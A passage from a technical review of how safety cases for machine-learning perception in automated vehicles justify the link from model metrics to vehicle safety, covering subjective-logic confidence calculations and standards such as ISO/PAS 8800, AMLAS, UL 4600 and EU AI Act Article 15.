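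### Who should provide the evidence?

Burton wrote in 2022 that researchers who present a method for machine-learning safety should demonstrate that it reduces the overall rate of safety-related failures. Burton and Herd later asked researchers only to consider how to demonstrate relevance and effectiveness.

Researchers do not always test whether a technique makes the whole system safer. *USC* (2022) trains object detectors to predict boxes that fully cover each object and are never further away than the object. The method reduced unsafe predictions in experiments, but the paper says that its benefit for the safety of the whole vehicle "is still to be investigated". Stating this is useful because it shows developers which test is missing.

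But inventors cannot establish a technique's relevance alone, because it depends on the vehicle. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) modelled the same probability of perception failure in different situations. At high speed, failures on open road affected safety more than failures at intersections, but at low speed, failures at intersections had the greater effect. A technique that prevents failures at intersections would therefore be more relevant to a slow city shuttle than to a motorway car. Salay and colleagues' calculation also depends on the car's brakes, its tracker and how often it meets stopped vehicles.

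The car's developers should therefore carry out the final demonstration, but the inventor should still test the technique first. An inventor can do this in an open simulator with two or three different planners, report failures with and without the technique, and publish the conditions in which it stopped helping. Schreier and colleagues' experiment shows that academic researchers can do such work. Car developers can skip the technique if it doesn't reduce collisions with any of the planners, but they still have to repeat the test in their own car even if it works with all of them.

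### Which systems can anyone argue are safe?

This evidence can be obtained for some systems. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions*, Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues (2021) developed a safety case with engineers from Porsche for a learned function in a car's chassis control system. They chose an algorithm that is robust to minor changes in its input and whose calculations people can explain. Burton and Herd later identified it as a form of learning vector quantisation, which classifies an input by comparing it with a small set of learned examples. The function's developers could determine the relevant properties of the model and its environment with high certainty. They called the resulting case convincing and attributed this partly to the function's relative simplicity.

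That judgement comes from the safety case itself. But the inference from test results to safety is shorter here than for a pedestrian detector, because a reviewer can inspect how the model reaches its answer and nobody has to define everything that might count as a pedestrian.

Burton and Herd generalise from considerations like these:

| Environment and task | Model | Can developers make a convincing argument? |
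|---|---|---|
| Highly uncertain | Well understood | Perhaps eventually, with continuous assurance |
| Well defined and fairly simple | Poorly understood | Possibly |
| Highly uncertain | Poorly understood | Not conceivable with current methods |

A deep network that looks for pedestrians in open city traffic belongs in the bottom row. Burton and Herd reached their 2023 verdict on that row by analysing the structure of safety arguments, and did not test it by trying to build one. They also give no measure of how uncertain an environment or a model has to be to belong in a given row, so developers could disagree about where their system fits. A car in the bottom row might still have an excellent safety record, but its developers would have had no convincing argument before release for expecting one.

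Developers can also move a system to another row. If the car becomes a shuttle that drives at walking pace on a fenced route and stops for any obstacle, the network's task is much simpler, though the network may be as hard to understand as before. At that speed, the shuttle can stop within a short distance, so it can tolerate longer runs of missed detections.

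## Can the doubt about an inference be expressed as a number?

Tests rarely remove all doubt about whether a technique makes a car safe enough, so whoever approves the safety case has to decide how much doubt to accept. A number would help them compare two arguments or find the weakest step in a single argument. For the OoD detector, they would want to know how confident they can be that it catches missed pedestrians, given that it flagged 95% of a benchmark's unfamiliar images.

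Engineers have tried several ways to calculate such a figure. Bayesian methods start with a prior probability and update it as evidence arrives. In the earlier example, a detector that catches enough missed pedestrians has a 90% chance of reaching the benchmark target, and one that doesn't has an 80% chance. If the developers initially think the detector is equally likely to be adequate or inadequate, reaching the target raises the probability that it is adequate from 50% to about 53%. The arithmetic is sound, but nobody has measured the 90% or the 80%, and these two figures are the asserted inference in numerical form. Herd and Burton, who review the methods, describe a Bayesian network by Denney and colleagues in which each source of doubt gets a probability for each of five levels of confidence. Denney and colleagues warned that choosing these probabilities is problematic when they rest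 only on subjective judgement.

Dempster–Shafer theory lets an engineer leave some belief uncommitted, for example by assigning 0.6 to a claim being true, 0.1 to its being false and 0.3 to "don't know". Wang and colleagues used the theory to rate the trustworthiness of a claim separately from the appropriateness of the inference that uses it. Critics say the theory's rule for combining beliefs sometimes gives counterintuitive results.

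Baconian methods measure confidence in a claim by counting how many of the doubts raised against it, called defeaters, have been eliminated. If reviewers raise five defeaters and eliminate three, confidence is 3/5. Herd and Burton stress that 3/5 here does not mean 60%, so it can't be combined with a measured rate such as recall. The ratio also depends on how reviewers list their doubts. If they add a sixth that is easy to refute, confidence rises to 4/6, although the difficult doubts remain.

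### From test counts to opinions

Most recent work on machine learning by Herd, Burton and their co-authors uses *subjective logic*, which Audun Jøsang developed from probability theory and Dempster–Shafer theory. *Subjective* refers to the fact that beliefs always belong to somebody, as *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* explains. An *opinion* about a claim $x$ has four parts:

$$\omega_x = (b, d, u, a), \qquad b + d + u = 1$$

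Belief $b$ supports the claim, disbelief $d$ counts against it, and uncertainty $u$ is uncommitted. The base rate $a$ is the belief someone would hold without any evidence, as Jøsang, in *Belief Calculus*, defines it, and is often 0.5. If testers observe $r$ successes and $s$ failures, the opinion is

$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+W}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+W}, \qquad u = \frac{W}{r+s+W}$$

where $W$ is usually 2. The expected chance of success is $b + a\,u$, so the base rate determines how much of the uncertainty counts in the claim's favour. Each opinion also corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible success rate is, from which the testers can calculate an interval.

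Herd and Burton apply this to a network that recognises German traffic signs. A highway pilot must return control to the driver at construction sites, so missing a construction sign could be hazardous. The network found 470 of the 480 construction signs in the test set, a recall of about 98%. The middle row below is their result, and the others show the same recall with less and more data:

| Signs found | Signs missed | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Lower end of 95% interval |
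|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 1 | 0.940 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 89.1% |
| 470 | 10 | 0.975 | 0.021 | 0.004 | 96.2% |
| 4,700 | 100 | 0.979 | 0.021 | 0.0004 | 97.5% |

Herd and Burton give 95.6% as the lower end of the 95% interval for their network, but that figure fits a 99% interval. Either way, the opinion so far has the same information as an ordinary confidence interval. Subjective logic adds rules for combining opinions, and these rules have to represent the inferences.

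### Should poor calibration count against recall?

Herd and Burton use a rule called *trust discounting*. One observer has an opinion $(b, d, u)$ about the recall, and another has an opinion $(b_T, d_T, u_T)$ about how far to trust the first. The second observer's opinion about the recall is then

$$b' = b_T\, b, \qquad d' = b_T\, d, \qquad u' = d_T + u_T + b_T\, u$$

Distrust of the first observer and uncertainty about it both become uncertainty about the recall. Herd and Burton derive the trust from the network's Brier score, which measures the squared error of its probabilities. Disbelief is the sum of the squared errors on construction signs, 2.148, divided by 482, and uncertainty is 2 divided by 482.

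| Opinion | Published | Recalculated from the formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | (0.975, 0.021, 0.004) | (0.975, 0.021, 0.004) |
| Calibration | (0.995, 0.004, 0.0002) | (0.991, 0.004, 0.004) |
| Recall after discounting | (0.971, 0.021, 0.01) | (0.967, 0.021, 0.013) |

The published uncertainty for calibration is about 20 times too small. It would be correct if the divisor were the whole test set of about 12,600 images, which may be how the error arose. The published lower bound after discounting is 94%. Recalculating the opinion and using a true 95% interval gives 94.3%, so the errors in the uncertainty and the interval roughly cancel.

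They then discount the result again for data coverage, the share of combinations of conditions (such as fog at night on a wet road) that the data set includes. They try a range of values for coverage rather than measuring it. The lower bound falls to about 91% at 99% coverage and 70% at 90% coverage. They conclude that a safety assessment should assume a recall of at most 94%.

It isn't clear that calibration should affect this figure. Herd and Burton argue that poor calibration may cause misclassifications and so bias the recall. But the testers compared the network's answers with labels and counted ten misses, and any misses caused by poor calibration would already be in that count.

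Temperature scaling would change the network's Brier score, and with it the discounted recall, but the network would still find exactly 470 signs. Two networks that gave identical answers to every image could therefore get different estimates of how many signs they miss.

The misses also count twice, since they lower the recall and worsen the Brier score. A network that picks the most probable class gives the true class of a missed sign a probability of at most 0.5, so each miss adds at least 0.25 to the sum of squared errors. Ten misses should add at least 2.5, which is more than the published sum of 2.148, so the calculation does not seem to follow the stated formula.

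The discount is large, even though Herd and Burton call the calibration fairly good. The recalculated opinion is as uncertain as one based on about 155 signs instead of 480. If the developers tested millions of signs and got the same Brier score, the opinion would still be as uncertain as one based on about 445 signs.

The discount for data coverage is easier to defend, because untested conditions are a reason to doubt that the network's recall will be the same on the road. But the formula treats a missing combination of conditions the same way whether drivers encounter it daily or once a decade. Discounting also isn't always cautious, since with a base rate of 0.5 it would raise the expected recall of a network that found only 20% of signs.

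The decision to discount one measurement by another is therefore an asserted inference. Herd and Burton concede that only further empirical analysis can show how well the resulting distributions represent the real statistical uncertainty.

### What an unknown fallback is worth

Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, turn the safety contract, which promises that the guarantees hold whenever the assumptions do, into a calculation. They need three opinions: whether the assumptions hold, whether the system meets its guarantees if they do, and whether it still meets them if they don't. *Conditional deduction* combines the three. It follows the law of total probability, which Jøsang (2016), in *Subjective Logic*, gives as

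$$p(y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) + p(\bar{x})\,p(y \mid \bar{x})$$

Here $x$ means that the assumptions hold, $\bar{x}$ that they don't, and $y$ that the system meets its guarantees. To evaluate the last term, developers have to account for what happens when the assumptions don't hold, which many safety arguments leave out.

The example is again a network that recognises construction signs, this time with 500 found and 10 missed:

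| Claim | Basis | Opinion | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera and weather are as assumed | Judgement: "very likely true with high confidence" | (0.874, 0.051, 0.075) | 0.911 |
| If so, the network recognises each sign | Test counts | (0.977, 0.020, 0.004) | 0.979 |
| If not, a fallback detects this and switches the function off | Nothing known | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 |
| The function meets its safety requirements | Deduction | (0.89, 0.018, 0.092) | 0.98 |

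The last figure is surprising because, if the fallback has the expectation of 0.5 given in the table, the law of total probability gives $0.911 \times 0.979 + 0.089 \times 0.5$, or about 0.94.

The difference comes from the base rate. The expectation is $b + a\,u$, where $b$ is the belief, $a$ the base rate and $u$ the uncertainty. With a belief of 0.89 and an uncertainty of 0.092, the expectation reaches 0.98 only if the base rate is about 0.98. A base rate of 0.5 would give 0.94. The published lower bound of 0.896 also fits a base rate of 0.98, whereas a base rate of 0.5 would give a lower bound of about 0.80.

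Such a base rate results if it has to equal the average of the two conditional expectations. Weighting them equally gives

$$a = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.977 + 0.004\,a) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0 + 1 \cdot a)$$

The solution is $a \approx 0.98$, whatever weights one chooses. The second bracket represents the unknown fallback. Since there is no evidence about the fallback, its expectation is $a$, which the equation sets equal to the network's measured success rate. This amounts to assuming that a fallback which may not exist works as well as the network does in good conditions.

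The same rule gives these results for other states of knowledge about the fallback:

| What the developers know about the fallback | Expectation of the top claim |
|---|---|
| It always works | 0.982 |
| Nothing | 0.980 |
| It works half the time | 0.937 |
| It never works | 0.892 |

If developers know nothing about the fallback, the expectation is almost as high as it would be with a perfect one, and it stays at 0.98 however likely the camera is to be outside its range. Developers who tested their fallback and found that it worked half the time would see the expectation fall from 0.980 to 0.937, so a team judged on this number would have a reason not to test. Herd and colleagues point out that the result carries significant uncertainty, and they use the lower bound to measure it, but the lower bound also depends on the base rate.

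Another problem is that the opinion's belief value estimates how often the network succeeds, not the probability that a claim about the network is true. The claim beneath the test result is that the network correctly classifies *each* construction sign image. The network missed ten, so the claim is false, yet its belief value is 0.977. If the requirement were at most one miss in 10,000, the same ten misses in 510 would be overwhelming evidence that the network does not meet it.

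To avoid mixing up the two, the developers can state the requirement as a rate and compare it with the interval. In *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) address how to choose target values. They use opinions about a function's properties and the evidence for them to work out how much confidence the evidence justifies. The formulas above give the target in a simple case. Suppose the system needs a recall of at least 98%. With 480 test signs, the lower end of the 95% interval exceeds 98% only if the network misses three or fewer, so the target for the measured recall would have to be about 99.4%. This target allows for sampling error but doesn't show that a recall of 98% is enough for safety.

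### A number on every inference

In *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) extend conditional deduction to the whole GSN diagram. Every arrow from a premise to a conclusion carries a warrant, which is a pair of opinions about the conclusion, one if the premise is true and one if it is false. A reviewer can therefore see and dispute an asserted inference.

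On the Bayesian example's figures, the chance that the OoD detector catches enough missed pedestrians is about 53% if it reached the benchmark target and 33% if it didn't. Even if we were certain that it reached the target, the conclusion would be only about 53% likely.

The numbers are hard to obtain. Herd and colleagues suggest counting positive and negative cases where data exist. For this arrow, the developers would need a collection of detectors that had reached the target, so that they could count how many also caught enough missed pedestrians. Without such data, experts would have to estimate the number, which would then be as much an assertion as the bare arrow.

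Herd and colleagues leave this problem aside in their example. They give every arrow the same warrant, with a belief of 0.95 and no disbelief if the premise is true, and complete disbelief if it is false. With complete belief in all the evidence, the top goal gets a belief of 0.86 and an uncertainty of 0.14, which they attribute to the warrants. If they had chosen a belief of 0.6 for each arrow, the same evidence would have supported the top goal much less.

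When there is little data on what happens if the premise is false, they recommend assuming high disbelief for the second opinion and documenting the choice. This is more cautious than treating the fallback as unknown, as the calculation did. In the traffic-sign example, complete disbelief in the fallback would reduce the expectation from 0.98 to 0.89.

The rules for combining evidence also rest on assumptions. *Cumulative fusion* adds up evidence from different sources and is valid only if the sources are independent. If two reports were based on the same 480 signs, fusing them would count 940 successes and 20 failures, and the uncertainty would halve without any new observation. Herd and colleagues say that arguments often violate independence in practice, for example when several metrics use the same data set or model. Some operators are also approximations. *An Empirical Evaluation of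 the Approximation of Subjective Logic Operators* (2018) uses random simulation to examine how close they come to calculations on the underlying distributions.

Earlier methods differ in which doubts they count. In a scheme by Yuan and colleagues, splitting some kinds of claim into parts adds no uncertainty, so the calculation cannot include doubt about whether the parts are enough. Idmessaoud and colleagues include doubt about each premise's link to the conclusion and about the combined premises, but their method needs more judgements. Herd and colleagues warn that their own method also needs more judgements as the argument grows. They cite a recent study in which practitioners' main concern about quantitative methods was the extra effort combined with poor guidance, and they describe practical adoption as weak.

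### Changing the number while the system drives

A confidence figure calculated before release becomes less relevant as roads and software change. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and two colleagues, 2026) attaches a *safety performance indicator* to a claim. This is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold counts as evidence against the claim.

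One example is a traffic-cone detector in a driving simulator. In tests before operation, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of about 95.7%. In operation, a monitor checks windows of ten frames. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance.

Under ordinary counting, one bad frame after 2,440 test cones would hardly change the opinion, so the calculation uses a different rule. It fuses each window's evidence with the existing opinion, then applies a penalty that moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the evidence of a violation. The penalty comes from a 2025 paper on defeaters in subjective logic by Herd, Diemert and others, which introduced two operators that let a reviewer's doubt reduce confidence in a claim by degrees instead of cancelling it.

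Herd and Heinemann call their rule non-Bayesian and prioritise a quick reaction over an exact probability. That is reasonable for an alarm, because a fleet operator wants to know at once if cones are going undetected, and the same signal could trigger more data collection or retraining. But after a few penalties, a belief of 0.8 no longer estimates how often the detector works or how likely the claim is to be true, so it should not be compared with an acceptance criterion.

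The choice of indicator also involves an inference. With a threshold of one half, a frame in which the detector misses 40% of the cones counts as a success. If this happened in every frame, confidence in the detector would grow even though its recall was only 60%. Frames without cones also count as successes, so driving along an empty road would increase confidence in cone detection. The developers could fix both problems by ignoring frames without cones and setting the threshold closer to the recall they need.

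The monitor also has to know how many cones were really there. The simulator supplies this number, but a real car would need another source. The method assumes that successive windows are independent, which is unlikely when the same badly lit cones stay in view for several seconds. Herd and Heinemann list this correlation as future work.

### One score for each situation

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) returns to rates and avoids much of the confusion between rates and claims. Its method divides the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keeps a separate opinion about the component's performance in each. It then combines these opinions according to how often each situation occurs. When it is uncertain which situation the car is in, the method splits the evidence between the possible situations. If there is an 80% chance that it is raining, a missed pedestrian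 counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 of a failure in dry weather.

They first simulated 5,000 operating cycles in eight situations with known failure rates, and the estimates moved towards the true values. Then they tested a detector on street images from a public driving data set. These are the results for people:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
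| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

A developer who saw only the top row would not know that recall was low in fog at dawn or dusk. Herd and colleagues treat this result as a reason for more testing or for restricting where the car may drive. The figures already support the stronger conclusion that recall is lower in these conditions, since the whole 95% interval, from about 10% to 44%, is well below the overall recall. However, the 22 people may come from just a few images, in which case they are not independent.

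The base rate also has more influence when there is little data. Changing it from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the expected recall in fog from 0.217 to 0.283 but hardly affects the result for clear days. The test set contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. For that case, the method gives an expected recall of 0.33 with an uncertainty of 0.67, which is more sensible than inferring a recall of zero from one observation.

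When Herd and colleagues recombine the situations, they get the same overall recall of 0.653 but about 21 times the uncertainty. They regard the larger uncertainty as better calibrated because it includes doubt about rare situations and about how often each situation occurs. This is doubtful because the 22 people in fog make up 0.09% of the total, so detecting all or none of them would change overall recall by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If the images are a random sample of driving, the ordinary interval for the pooled recall also already covers chance variation in the mix of situations.

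Most of the increase probably comes from dividing the data. A situation with $n$ people has an uncertainty of $2/(n+2)$ and accounts for $n/N$ of all $N$ people. If the calculation averages the uncertainties by share, each reasonably common situation adds about $2/N$, which is roughly the uncertainty of the whole pool. Twenty situations would then produce about 20 times the uncertainty, even if the detector performed identically in all of them. The separate results are therefore more useful than the combined one. Developers can also reweight them for a foggier city, which they can't do with a pooled score.

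Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their situations are too broad to treat people in dark clothing at night separately, and that the method weights every miss equally. Finer situations would need much more data, because each new condition multiplies the number of combinations. The combined figure, they add, leaves out situations that nobody has encountered or thought of, and no value of $u$ in these calculations covers those situations.

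### What would make a confidence figure credible?

In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments. Supporters of subjective logic accept at least part of their criticism. Herd and colleagues say this work showed extensively that no formalism can, by itself, guarantee the confidence it computes, and that engineers have to understand how their choice of evidence affects the result.

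The traffic-sign calculations support this. A badly chosen discount made recall depend on probabilities that affected none of the network's answers, and an unstated base rate made an unknown fallback look nearly perfect. In both cases the operators worked as defined. A reader who saw only the final figure would have had no reason to suspect either problem.

To check whether a confidence method is calibrated, researchers could collect many safety claims it rated at 90% and count how many turned out to be true. None of these papers does this. The simulation in *CUBICS* comes closest, but it tests whether the method recovers failure rates, not whether it assigns the right confidence to an argument. A calibration study would be hard to carry out because serious failures are rare and developers change their systems after finding one.

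Supporters have two good replies. First, reviewers already make these judgements, and writing down a number lets others challenge them. The unknown fallback illustrates this, since the published table contains enough information for a reader to find the problem. A safety case that only described the argument as "convincing" would not provide that information. Second, nobody has to calculate confidence for a whole car. The *CUBICS* paper proposes statistical evidence for selected components and qualitative reasoning for the rest.

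Numbers are also useful for comparing the effects of different doubts, even if they are inaccurate. Suppose the developers accept the benchmark result but can only say that the chance it implies the detector catches enough pedestrians is somewhere between 30% and 90%. Their confidence in the conclusion then has the same range. Testing another 10,000 benchmark images would barely change that range, but checking the detector against recorded misses could narrow it considerably.

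## Do standards and official guidance require the link to be justified?

The main standards for AI in road vehicles require developers to justify the step from a model's properties to the safety of the car, but they leave developers and assessors to decide how strong the justification must be. The EU's AI Act is less demanding. Its article on accuracy and robustness requires both properties but doesn't require an argument that they make the system safe.

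The documents differ in status. ISO 21448 (2022), on hazards that arise without a fault, is a full international standard. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, adapts it and ISO 26262 to AI and is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026. On 7 October 2026 it registered two parts of a successor, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions, and *Part 2*, on general requirements. Detailed requirements for machine learning would follow in later parts, so ISO/PAS 8800 remains the published text for now.

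UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous products, with a third edition from 2023. The University of York has produced two voluntary methods. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out one, and *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out the other. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued non-binding guidance on machine learning in aviation in 2024. Of these texts, only Article 15 of the AI Act is itself law.

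| Document | Must developers measure the property? | Must they argue that it is relevant? | Must they show that it is effective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | It prescribes no model property; they test the function against validation targets | The targets must support the acceptance criterion | For the whole function |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes, if an AI safety requirement depends on it | Yes, but a link to an insufficiency can be enough | For the combined measures and the integrated system |
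| UL 4600 | If the safety case relies on it | Yes, in the safety case | Yes, with monitoring in operation |
| AMLAS | Yes, always for performance and robustness | Yes, with validation results | For the integrated component |
| BIG Argument | Through AMLAS | Yes, up to the whole system | Through the system-level argument |
| EASA guidance | Yes | Through the safety assessment | For the system |
| Article 15 | Yes for accuracy; robustness must be "appropriate" | No, though other parts of the Act come close | No |

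### Who turns a crash rate into a target for the model?

ISO 21448 requires developers to set validation targets and explain why meeting them shows that the acceptance criterion is satisfied. If the criterion allows one harmful event per million hours of driving, a suitable target might be three million hours without such an event, which gives about 95% confidence that the criterion is met. This target applies to the car's behaviour, and the standard has no table that converts it into a robustness score for a neural network.

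ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't supply the conversion either. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that somebody has already divided the vehicle's risk limit into error rates and other targets for the AI component. According to the paper, this hasn't been done for level 3 systems, which drive themselves in limited conditions and ask a person to take over when necessary.

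AMLAS has the same boundary. Its first diagram, the scoping pattern, contains the claim that the machine-learning component satisfies its allocated safety requirements and, beside it, the assumption that the system's safety engineers identified those requirements correctly. Hawkins and colleagues say that the argument for this assumption should be in the safety case for the whole system. This division of work is reasonable, but a developer could follow AMLAS carefully and still start from a target that nobody has derived.

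The BIG Argument is an attempt to join the two levels. The University of York describes it as combining AMLAS with SACE, the university's method for assuring a whole autonomous system in a complex environment. "BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, and the argument also covers ethical issues and general-purpose AI. Habli and colleagues keep norms from older safety engineering, including traceability. For the pedestrian detector, this would mean that a reviewer can follow each target up to a hazard. A traceable link can still be wrong, so someone has to check the reasoning at each step.

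### The two routes in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 sets no pass marks because, according to its introduction, applications of AI vary too much and the technology changes too quickly for detailed requirements to achieve an acceptably low risk. Each project has to produce its own assurance argument instead.

ISO sells the full text, but Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, lists many of its requirements. Hawkins sits on the British committee that mirrors ISO's work in this area. Three of the requirements he lists bear directly on asserted inference:

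- Developers must justify that the detailed AI safety requirements are reasonable. They can do so by showing that these requirements *either* secure the safety requirements allocated to the AI system *or* prevent or mitigate its insufficiencies.
- They must support the effectiveness of their chosen combination of design and development measures with an argument.
- They must confirm that the AI system fulfils its allocated safety requirements once it is part of the larger system.

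The word "or" in the first requirement still allows the original mistake. The developers of the car in the pedestrian example could require their OoD detector to flag 95% of unfamiliar images, and justify this by saying that the network is unreliable on such images and the detector mitigates this. That would trace the requirement to an insufficiency without showing that the detector flags the images in which the network misses pedestrians.

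The other two requirements should reveal the gap, but the second applies to the measures in combination. If radar prevents nearly all the harm, the combination can be effective even if the OoD detector contributes nothing. The third could show that the car still loses too many pedestrians, if the allocated requirement is specific enough to test.

ISO/PAS 8800 also contains an example argument in an annex. The 2024 draft includes sample assurance claim points for an assumption, an inference and an item of evidence, which closely match the three types of assertion that Hawkins and others distinguished in 2011. The committee therefore knew about the problem and offered a way to handle it, but the annex is informative, which in ISO's terms means that developers don't have to follow it.

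### A stop-sign detector that meets its target and fails its requirement

Hawkins's report applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a network that detects stop signs. The system's safety engineers begin with a permissible number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. They use this number, the camera's frame rate, and the car's speed and brakes to derive requirements for the network. It must detect stop signs in 95% of frames in which one is within 80 metres, and locate them to within 1.2 metres. A third requirement limits false detections. The journal version of the example, in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), states this requirement more clearly: the chance of a false stop sign must be below 1% per frame.

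Whether these requirements are adequate depends on the rest of the car. At ten frames per second, a false-positive rate of just under 1% per frame would still allow a false stop sign about every ten seconds. That is tolerable only if the planning software brakes only after a sign is detected in several frames.

The next step replaces all three requirements with one, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines how many signs the network finds, how many false detections it makes and how closely its boxes match the labels. The developers must then justify the 0.90 threshold. Hawkins proposes calculating distances from the images and showing that a box that violates the precision target also violates the 1.2-metre requirement.

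This check would show only that a network which fails the precision target also fails the safety requirement, but the developers need to know that a network which passes the target also satisfies the requirement. Paterson and colleagues say this stage of AMLAS demonstrates that the two sets of requirements are equivalent. Equivalence would have to be shown in both directions, but they propose the same one-way check.

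A network can meet the 0.90 target for average precision and still fail the requirement to detect signs in 95% of frames. Suppose it finds the sign in 92% of frames, always draws an accurate box and never reports a false sign. Its precision is perfect up to 92% recall, so its average precision is 0.92.

The developers could avoid this inference by using their labelled images to measure the share of frames, the false detections and the position errors separately, each against its own limit. Hawkins and colleagues warned in the original AMLAS guidance that relying too heavily on a single measure is likely to produce systems that meet their acceptance criteria but behave in unintended ways.

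The second machine-learning requirement, robustness, is that the same precision must hold across four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs. These levels give 1,728 combinations, though some may be impossible. The example's data set has about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, an average of 30 images per combination and less than one per combination for each kind of sign. The developers fill gaps with synthetic images.

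Fog gets special attention because it is difficult for the car's camera. The detector has to be at least as good in fog as a competent human driver. The reported evidence is that the selected model's precision stays above 0.90 at artificial haze settings up to 0.5. This evidence doesn't show how well people see stop signs through the same haze, or how far they could see in real fog of that density. Agnihotri and colleagues found, for a different task, that scores in artificial fog can be a poor guide to scores in real fog.

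Hawkins says that the example covers a single iteration and only some of the specification's requirements, so it would be unfair to treat it as a finished safety case. Hawkins also suggests that test results might lead developers to restrict the car to a certain level of fog. But the example stops at verification of the component, before the tests in the complete vehicle that could show whether a precision of 0.90 was enough. Developers who copy it would therefore repeat its weak inference without the tests most likely to reveal the weakness.

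### What the York patterns make developers defend

AMLAS requires an explicit claim that the machine-learning requirements are a valid development of the allocated safety requirements. Developers must support this claim with validation results and explain why their validation method is adequate. The pedestrian example lacks this link, which AMLAS requires developers to state as a claim that a reviewer can reject. SMIRK's developers, who followed AMLAS, had to explain what their OoD detector was for.

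Hawkins and colleagues describe two common ways to validate the claim. Experts can review the documents and judge whether the requirements will make the system safe, or developers can simulate a system whose component obeys the requirements and observe what happens. Simulation is the stronger test, and developers can run it before they have trained a model.

For the pedestrian car, developers could simulate an OoD detector that flags exactly 95% of unfamiliar encounters, but they would have to decide which ones it misses. At the failure rate in the earlier example, random misses would let through about ten failures per 1,000 unfamiliar encounters, compared with 50 if the network also failed on every encounter the detector missed. Developers who simulate only random misses may approve a requirement that permits a dangerous detector. AMLAS doesn't require them to simulate the worse case, or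 to run any simulation, since it also accepts expert review.

The verification pattern comes later and covers whether the finished model meets its requirements. Developers can use testing, formal proof or both. If they use proof, they have to justify their translation of the safety requirement into a mathematical property. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate why with a proof that a network's answer stays the same if pixel values change by less than 0.06. Unusually for guidance, they directly criticise this popular kind of evidence, saying that it does little to inform a user about robustness in rain.

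The patterns treat some doubts more thoroughly than others. AMLAS attaches assurance claim points to the data and the model, so developers have to explain how they produced both. Paterson and colleagues say that confidence arguments may also be appropriate for the description of the environment and the other context in the scoping pattern, but omit them to keep the diagram clear. The original guidance also includes a claim that the test platform represents the real one, but doesn't develop it.

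UL 4600 is broader than AMLAS and less specific about how to write the argument for a model. It requires a safety case for the whole product, with evidence and reasoning for its claims, and an independent assessment. It also requires safety performance indicators to check those claims in operation. For the OoD detector, a useful indicator would be the share of missed pedestrians that it failed to flag, measured with radar or reviewed video. The share of images flagged would be easier to collect, but using it would repeat the original mistake, because it doesn't measure whether the detector flags missed pedestrians.

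EASA's guidance has a similar structure for aircraft. Applicants define the conditions in which a model will operate, test its performance and robustness, and account for its performance in the system's safety assessment. Aviation has an advantage because applicants already work from limits on the probability of each failure condition. Pai's calculation for No Entry signs started from such a limit, but he still had to defend assumptions such as independence.

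### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout their life. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults within the system or its environment. Providers can achieve robustness through measures such as backups and fail-safe plans.

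After a postponement, these duties apply from December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. They don't apply directly to cars or aircraft, but the Act requires the European Commission to take them into account when it writes further rules under the laws for those vehicles.

Article 15 probably covers a system that monitors a pedestrian crossing and controls the traffic lights, because the Act's list includes safety components used in managing road traffic. The provider must achieve an appropriate level of robustness, but Article 15 does not require the provider to argue that the chosen measure of robustness affects whether vehicles hit people.

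Other provisions partly fill this gap. Article 9 requires providers to manage risks to health and safety, judge the remaining risk acceptable, and test against metrics and thresholds appropriate to the system's purpose. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe why the performance metrics are appropriate for the particular system. An assessor could use this requirement to ask for the missing inference, though a provider might reply that the metric is widely used.

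"Appropriate" is too vague to test. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing harmonised standards to make such requirements workable, including one on accuracy and robustness. Before robustness can be tested, somebody has to choose a metric, a set of conditions and a pass mark. A general standard can define metrics and procedures, but the Act also covers software that sorts job applications, and no single pass mark could suit both that and a pedestrian crossing. Providers will probably still have to choose and defend their own thresholds.

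Work on two ISO technical reports for road vehicles, DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* and *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, began on 2 June 2026. ISO's technical reports give information and don't set requirements, so neither would oblige a developer to use a particular test.

### Could passing a robustness test replace the argument?

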